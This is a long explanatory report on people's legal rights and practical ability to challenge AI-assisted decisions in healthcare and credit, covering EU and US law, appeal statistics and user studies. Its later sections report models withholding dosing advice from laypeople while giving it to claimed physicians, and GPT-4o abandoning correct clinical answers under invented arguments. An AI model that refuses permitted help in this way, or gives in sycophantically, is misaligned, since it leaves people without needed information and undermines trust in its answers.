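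Critics of a right to explanation would rather have independent institutions certify that models are safe, as they do for medicines. That would spare people the work, but Huang and Grote object that it leaves individuals with no part in decisions about their own lives. (Grote himself co-wrote a paper that takes the critics' side.) A hospital also couldn't learn from a certificate about changes in one patient's circumstances, such as a carer who stopped coming in the spring.

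Institutions can take on much of the burden of challenging decisions while preserving people's right to challenge them. The bank could ask all its applicants to check their records before it decides, instead of waiting for the few who suspect a mistake. A hospital could look for similar errors after each successful challenge. If one daughter shows that the social-care feed stopped updating in March, the hospital can correct the entries of every affected patient, even if their families never asked.

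## What the law requires and how often people use it

A hospital may choose to correct every affected record after one successful challenge, but patients and applicants can insist only on what the law requires. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are software that refuses an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human involvement.

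An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to state their case, have a human step in, and contest the decision. An organisation can base a fully automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

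Most AI-assisted judgments seem to fall outside Article 22 because a professional makes the final decision. If the ward doctor accepts "suitable for discharge" with one click, a human has decided, and her patient may have fewer rights than someone whose loan application was refused by a computer. But the EU's data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that Article 22 still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

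### When a credit score is already a decision

Companies could also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one calculating a score and another making the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ruled this out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

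That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The CJEU held that it is. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in her protection. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

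Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scores.

Under the ruling, how closely people follow a score matters, as well as whether a person is involved. The CJEU gave no percentage, but a hospital whose doctors accepted an outside company's score in 98% of cases would have reason to worry. The hospital's position is less clear if it runs the software itself, because the Court was concerned about a three-party arrangement in which one party had the information and another made the decision.

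The result is in tension with the case for deference. As the override log example showed, staff may agree with a system almost every time because it is almost always right. A system that deserves to be followed is therefore more likely to produce output that counts as a decision in law, so good advice can bring an organisation under Article 22 just as rubber-stamping can. This seems acceptable, since a person refused because of an accurate score still needs an explanation from whoever produced it.

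### What the person must be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what such an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her included a score that showed very good credit. It also said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal.

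An Austrian court had ruled that CK was entitled to more information, and a court in Vienna had to enforce that ruling. It appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required, and what should happen if the information was a trade secret.

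The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The company also can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. The explanation is meant to let people use their right to contest the decision, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons for it. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

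A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This review is a sensible compromise, although CK has to rely on the regulator or court to notice a mistake that she might have spotted herself.

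The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different. A counterfactual explanation like this gives weak grounds for a challenge by itself. The judgment also points to two rights that are often more useful. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that they are correct, and Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. Both rights apply whether or not a decision was automated.

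For the patient on the ward, these ordinary rights may matter more than Article 22. Even though a doctor made the decision, she, or her daughter acting for her, could ask for the record, find that it still lists the carer who stopped coming in the spring, and have the entry corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the three kinds of evidence they think can overturn a decision. Their argument is strongest for wrong data. It is harder to see how a student could use *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to find out what 99 other versions of a model would have concluded, since the ruling concerns the procedure that the company actually applied.

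### Who must be able to override and who may ask why

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with software, as well as those that software makes alone. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

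Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the deployer's duties as an extension of existing data-protection and employment law, because they also include telling people about the use of AI and informing or consulting workers.

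The two articles cover much of what the ward doctor needs, but they barely address her workload. A hospital could train her well and give her full authority, yet still leave her eleven more patients to see. Her lawyer might argue that "support" includes enough time, but Article 26 sets no minimum. The articles also don't entitle the doctor to an answer when she reports that the system is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the part AI played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

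Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", so it can cover a judgment made by a person with AI advice. But it gives a right to an explanation, not a right to have the decision reconsidered. The explanation covers only a small part of what Ploug and Holm think a patient should be able to learn. A patient might find out that the AI ranked her below the cut-off and that a manager followed the ranking, but not necessarily which patients the developer tested the AI on. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already grants the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that people subject to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR must rely on the GDPR instead.

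### Which medical systems are covered, and from when

Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so it excludes many diagnostic systems, which are high-risk because they are medical devices under Annex I. The health-related uses in Annex III include assessing eligibility for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. If a public hospital used software to allocate places in a rehabilitation unit, a patient who was refused a place could probably ask for an explanation under Article 86. She probably couldn't if a scan-reading system missed her fracture, unless the system also had a use listed in Annex III.

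This distinction is strange, since a missed fracture can harm a patient at least as much as a refused place harms an applicant. Other rules protect patients from faulty devices and negligent doctors, but they mostly address whether the device is safe or the doctor careful enough, and a patient may only want to know what the software advised.

In July 2026 the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report gives the new dates, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the old ones.

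| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply | They now apply from | Within Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III, such as deciding on public healthcare services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Yes, except critical infrastructure |
| AI in a regulated product under Annex I, such as many diagnostic devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No, unless its use is also in Annex III |

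The date for Article 86 is less certain. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus*, a software company's guide to the changes, says that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. A deployer could argue that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, and that until they apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A court may have to settle the question.

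The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could also change again. Taylor Wessing reports that lawmakers considered but rejected moving them to a part of Annex I with lighter duties. But according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could still free medical devices from the high-risk requirements. A hospital planning for August 2028 is therefore preparing for duties that could be removed.

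### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people concerned and lets them state their case, get human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so the change affects borrowers more than patients.

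The British Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. An organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This is close to the question the CJEU asked about SCHUFA, although that judgment doesn't bind British courts. A doctor's quick click might not count as meaningful involvement, but the Act doesn't specify how much thought is enough, and the patient can't easily find out how long the doctor spent.

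The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, but several states regulate AI in health insurance. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide that a health plan will refuse, delay or change care because it is medically unnecessary. Any AI tool the plan uses must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on group data. Texas passed a stricter law in 2025, SB 815, which forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

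An insurer can appear to follow a rule that a doctor must decide even if the doctor barely reviews the claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had picked out the claims. Cigna disputed the report. These refusals came after treatment, whereas SB 1120 is mainly about approving care, but reviews that fast could hardly comply with SB 1120, which requires the professional to consider the patient's history. A regulator would have to examine the insurer's logs to find such reviews, because a signature doesn't show how long a review took.

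State laws of this kind also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating coverage under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, or under health plans that employers fund themselves.

### What happens to 1,000 denials

Medicare Advantage has unusually good figures on how often people use a right to appeal. Its insurers require *prior authorization* for many services, meaning a doctor needs the insurer's approval before the patient gets the care. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a report by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

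The rates are easier to understand as numbers of people. The table also includes Kaiser, the insurer with the lowest appeal rate, and traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which requires prior authorization for far fewer services.

| Of every 1,000 denials | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 | 984 | 936 |
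| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 8 | 46 |
| Appealed and reversed, at least partly | 93 | 8 | 18 |

The 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to all denials, because appealed cases aren't a random sample. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, which would make the other 885 denials more defensible than the appealed ones. Illness could have the opposite effect if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

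The figures don't show how many of the 1,000 denials would have been reversed if all had been appealed. The number could be anywhere from 93, if every unappealed denial was right, to 978, if every one would have been reversed. Even a fairly low error rate among the 885 unappealed denials would matter. If one in five would have been reversed, 177 people went without care they could have had, nearly twice as many as the 93 who won their appeals. The two groups would be equal in size at a rate of about 10.5%, so unless the insurers were very accurate in the cases nobody challenged, appeals missed more reversible denials than they corrected.

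More recent figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025. They denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. If the appeal rate was still 11.5%, about 77 of every 1,000 denials would have been reversed. The two reports cover different insurers and requests and calculate their averages differently, so the fall in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that denials became more accurate.

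Reversal rates differ between programmes. In 2025, large insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. Medicare Advantage, unlike the other two programmes, automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. If so, patients benefit from a second review they didn't have to request. But the programmes also cover different patients and services, so the automatic review may explain only part of the difference in reversal rates.

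These figures don't show how many denials involved AI. People may have denied some requests without software, and software may have approved most of the requests that were granted. KFF describes a bill in Congress that would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. This information also matters for traditional Medicare, because the government began a trial in January 2026 that uses AI to help review requests for certain services in six states. Without such data, the figures show how often people use a right to challenge, but can't be used to compare AI with human reviewers.

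### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about AI in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with earlier patients to predict how long she will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota and asked to represent others in the same position.

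The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that the company continued the practice because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

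The complaint treats the 90% as the tool's error rate, but even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the denials that somebody appealed, which is also the problem with the KFF figures. The 0.2% isn't comparable with KFF's 11.5%, since most policyholders have no denial to appeal. A better test would be to have independent clinicians review a random sample of the denials without seeing the prediction.

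It would also help to know how free the staff were to depart from the tool. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a predicted stay of 20 days, a case manager could then change the length by less than five hours in either direction. If the report is right, staff had to follow the tool almost exactly, even though it was nominally a guide, and however accurate its predictions were.

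Federal rules already restrict this kind of use. A 2023 rule bars Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, as KFF explains. In February 2024 guidance, the agency that runs Medicare added that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care. An insurer can therefore use the prediction to plan ahead, but it has to assess the actual patient before it stops paying.

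In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed two to continue: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care. The judge didn't decide whether the company had let the tool replace them, so the central allegations remained unproven.

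### Green's argument against oversight rules

Many of these laws rely on a person who can catch the software's mistakes. The researcher Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies, some of which restrict solely automated decisions while others require a person to have discretion or meaningful input. His argument can be set out like this:

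1. Governments allow agencies to use algorithms that might be inaccurate or unfair, on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference.
3. Studies show that people generally can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice and sometimes introduce biases of their own.
4. Oversight therefore leaves many of the original flaws in place.
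5. The rule nevertheless reassures the public and lets the agency and the developer shift responsibility onto the overseer. It thus helps to legitimize systems that nobody should have adopted.

Experiments can directly test only the third premise, and the results are mixed. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, but physicians in the simulated intensive care unit were much more likely to stop a dangerous dose than a safe one. So people can oversee some systems on some tasks. Green's premise is better read as a warning against assuming that they can, which is enough to support his criticism of a law that requires oversight but not evidence that it works.

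The last premise, that a rule legitimizes bad systems, requires different evidence, showing either that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected or that the public objects less. The moral crumple zone gives some reason to expect the shift in responsibility, but it doesn't show how often oversight rules cause it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, helps clarify what "legitimize" means here. He uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, as people's belief that someone exercises power rightfully, which they can hold even about an institution that doesn't deserve it. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He argues that such a body can make the decisions less arbitrary but can't justify giving a private company so much power over public speech. By the same reasoning, a careful human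 reviewer may make an insurer's denials fairer without showing that the insurer was right to introduce the tool.

Abiri still sees value in review. He thinks people need a "credible second look", with impartial reviewers and remedies that can correct the rules as well as individual outcomes, which is much more than an override box on a hospital ward offers.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that institutions could specify and test it like any other safeguard. Before buying a dosing system, for instance, a hospital could require its doctors to stop at least 80% of the dangerous doses in a simulation while refusing no more than 30% of the safe ones. The physicians in intensive care would have passed. The hospital could repeat the test each year under the usual workload and interruptions, and withdraw the system or add another check if the doctors failed.

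The AI Act leaves room for testing whether doctors catch planted errors. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and Data Protection Report explains that the postponement gives the EU's standards bodies time to describe how providers can comply. Green's fears would be confirmed if the standards required only a stop button and a training module, but requiring evidence from planted-error tests would address many of them. Doctors may be more alert in a simulation than on their three-hundredth routine case, but the tests would still give a hospital an estimate of how many errors its doctors miss.

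Green's position is closer to this reply than it may seem. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful test would settle. Even if a hospital proved that its doctors catch nearly every wrong discharge recommendation, its patients could still object to what the hospital chose to predict.

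## Citizens who use AI advice

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who can't follow the record or doesn't know what to ask. Many people now ask a chatbot for help with both. The daughter of the patient on the ward could paste the discharge summary into one, ask whether her mother should be going home, and have it draft a complaint. Good answers would prepare her to question the doctor in the morning, but bad ones might lead her to drop a sound objection or use her few minutes with the doctor to raise a mistaken one.

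Patients looked up health information long before chatbots existed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches encouraged some of them to take a more active part in consultations, though they often still treated the physician as the main authority. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot combines the information into one answer, fits it to the details the person gives, and takes follow-up questions.

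### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the main randomized trial of whether this helps, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In late 2024 they gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

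The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) and Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before it answers. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

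| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

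The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. The difference in choosing the right action was not significant. In all four groups, most people chose the wrong action, usually because they underestimated the urgency.

Both users and models contributed to the failures. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, and nine of those never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

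The second breakdown was at least as serious. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of users put one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were right, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

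On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing what to do, which probably matters more to someone with a bad headache, who can rightly call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong. The trial also counted an answer as right if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic.

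Some users questioned the model. One held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. Two others seem to have trusted the model because it came across like a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

### Newer models and simulated patients

All three models in the Oxford trial are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound, but add that better models may not help real users much if the problem lies in the conversation between user and model. No one seems to have replicated the trial yet with members of the public and models from 2026.

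Most newer studies do not include members of the public. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on written cases. It responded to an earlier study in which a consumer health system underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four cases, each presented in 16 versions. The newer study argues that test design affects how many failures researchers find, which is a good reason not to treat any single percentage as a model's error rate.

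*MedRoundsQA* (2026) used simulated patients to study the conversation itself, examining 943 failed consultations with GPT-4o and two other models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers thought decisive, such as whether a breathless patient gets worse lying down. In 40%, the model had enough information but did not commit to a diagnosis. Both problems grew when the simulated patient had low literacy and described symptoms vaguely. If real patients are similar, chatbots are least useful to the people who most need help questioning a doctor.

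Simulated patients are a poor guide to real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing each participant, and these simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Simulated users' scores on each scenario were only weakly related to how often people chose the right action, and were unrelated to how often people named a relevant condition.

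### Trusting a wrong answer

People can question AI advice only if they suspect it might be wrong. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would act on the inaccurate answers, including by seeking medical attention they didn't need.

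The study used GPT-3, so it provides little evidence of how often today's chatbots are wrong. Its finding about readers may still apply, because newer models write even more fluently. The comparison is also a little unfair to the participants, because laypeople often ask medical questions precisely because they don't know enough to judge the answer by reading it, and in real life they can look for a second source.

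Trust may also depend on which AI system people use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians thought accurate. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but the ChatGPT result suggests that a fuller answer can be more correct but less usable.

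### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for when a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over one well-defined task, such as doing a sum with a calculator, and stays in charge of the rest.

The three experiments had 1,372 participants and used versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

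People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gap between the two conditions had an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.81, which is large by the usual convention. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment and when people were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback in the third, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on reasoning tests were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers.

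The results clearly show that wrong answers make people less accurate, but they are less clear evidence of surrender. As with doctors, people can lose accuracy when the advice is wrong and still gain overall. On these figures, they gain overall whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. Most chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles, and participants had no reason to expect that someone had instructed this one to mislead them. Someone who relies on a usually reliable source without checking every answer will show the same pattern, and may be behaving sensibly.

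Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that relying on an answer is justified only if the user can, among other things, inspect its basis and contest it. Accuracy isn't enough, because one person may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence and another because it sounded authoritative, and a test of accuracy scores them the same. The user has to be able to find out whether a source supports the particular claim, and to correct the system if it doesn't, so a list of links isn't enough either.

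Surrender may not be a new phenomenon. Clinicians who follow wrong suggestions show much the same behaviour, which researchers have long called automation bias. Shaw and Nave reply that their theory also covers how people decide when to delegate, trust or overrule AI. They also call AI a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but that idea isn't needed to explain their results, because the simpler claim that people often believe chatbots predicts them too. The work is still a preprint, and a riddle about a bat and a ball gives people no knowledge of their own to check the answer against. The daughter on the ward, who knows that the carer stopped coming, might hold on to that fact more firmly than to the answer to a sum.

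### Whose challenge a system heeds

People can argue with a chatbot, so it matters whether the chatbot responds to what they say or to who they seem to be. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with matched questions. In one, a woman takes a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. Her psychiatrist has retired and she has ten days of pills left. A model told her to contact her psychiatrist. When someone claiming to be a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, the model gave a detailed plan for reducing the dose.

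IatroBench has 60 scenarios, 22 of which come in a layperson's version and a physician's version. It scores responses from 0 to 4 for *omission harm*, the harm a response could do by leaving out something the person needs. On average, answers to laypeople scored 0.38 points worse than answers to physicians. All five models in the comparison scored worse on answers to laypeople, and the gap was widest for Anthropic's Claude Opus, at 0.65. According to IatroBench's *The Identity Gap*, the comparison leaves out GPT-5.2 because a content filter blocked a third of its answers to physicians, which reversed that model's gap.

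The models could evidently provide this information but left it out. The gap appeared for steps that safety training tends to discourage, such as giving doses, but not for other advice. A language model did much of the scoring, and one of the tested models was also a scorer. Without that model, the gap falls to 0.27 but is still statistically significant.

Some of this caution may be justified, because a physician can examine the patient and correct a mistake in the plan, while a frightened person alone at home may follow a faulty plan exactly. But advising someone to call a psychiatrist who has retired protects nobody. The models also can't check who is asking, so the policy mostly benefits people who are willing to lie about being a doctor.

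Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, studied what happens when someone disagrees with a model. GPT-4o by itself got 88 of 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases wrong, and the researchers counted how many of those 88 it got right when someone supplied the correct answer.

- A specialist who gave no reasons moved GPT-4o from wrong to correct in 36.4% of cases (32 of the 88).
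- A medical student who gave reasons did so in 58.0% (51).
- A specialist who gave reasons did so in 89.8% (79).

Reasons made more difference than rank, which is encouraging for people without titles, but rank still mattered when the reasons were identical. GPT-4o's accuracy over all the questions fell from 71.4% without help to 68.2% when a student gave the right answer without reasons. A human who dismissed a correct answer because of who gave it might be committing testimonial injustice. However, students do make more mistakes than specialists, so a title is some evidence when there is no other.

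These results don't show that GPT-4o judges reasons well. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues let it answer first, then challenged its correct answers with plausible but invented arguments for a wrong one. It changed 31.2% of its correct answers to the wrong one, even though nobody claimed any authority. GPT-4o had written the invented arguments, so anyone with a chatbot can get similar ones for almost any conclusion. When the model was merely told that a clinical guideline supported its first answer, it almost never changed that answer, though it never saw the guideline.

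The experiment included no patients, and the good reasons were the question bank's own explanations of the correct answers. Few patients could write such explanations, and what they do know, such as when a pain began, doesn't look like an expert argument. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) does include laypeople, alongside physicians, nurses and students, in a study of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to move towards the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. It found that invented evidence makes models more likely to give in when it is part of the first question, but less likely when a user raises it later as a challenge. This seems to conflict with the result from Zhu and colleagues, whose invented arguments worked well as a later challenge. The wording of the evidence or the choice of models may explain the difference. Either way, a chatbot may give in to an objection without having learned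 anything from it, and the user can't easily tell whether it has.

### Reading a record and writing an appeal

AI has also helped some people question professionals. In 2023 the *Independent* reported on an American boy with chronic pain whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors. She typed the notes from his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. Such stories show that AI can help, but not how often it does, because the press rarely covers cases in which ChatGPT sent a parent to the wrong specialist.

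*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, often in their homes. Koh, a father in Singapore, hadn't known what to ask about support for his autistic son. He said that with a chatbot's help he could test whether the clinicians were "worth their expertise", and that he no longer felt out of control. Being able to test their advice is close to what epistemic standing requires of the person who objects, though the clinicians still have to answer him.

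Koh was unusual, because participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in getting tasks done or thinking clearly. People with unpredictable lives and little support used chatbots for the widest range of problems and felt they gained most, while those who doubted their own judgment tended to defer to the chatbot. Google funded the study and employs four of its nine authors, and the findings rest largely on self-reports. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory.

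Patients can find errors once they see their records. In a 2020 survey by Sigall Bell and colleagues of about 23,000 American patients who had read their doctors' notes, 21% reported a mistake, and about two in five of those thought it was serious. The survey predates chatbots, so it doesn't show that AI helps people find more errors, but it suggests that a tool that made notes easier to read could help. In a 2024 study at NYU Langone Health, Jonah Zaretsky and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries in plain language. The average reading level fell from about eleventh grade to sixth. Physicians raised safety concerns in 18 of 100 reviews, mostly because the new version had left something out. An omission like that could remove the line about the carer that the daughter would need to see.

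The most useful evidence on written challenges comes from finance. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector over more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints that a language model had probably helped to write were more likely to win some relief from the company. People who use AI may differ in other ways, and detectors make mistakes, but in follow-up experiments readers also found complaints more persuasive after ChatGPT had edited them. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with about 18% of the text in such complaints by late 2024, and found slightly more use in areas with less formal education. So AI may reduce one inequality in who is able to challenge a decision.

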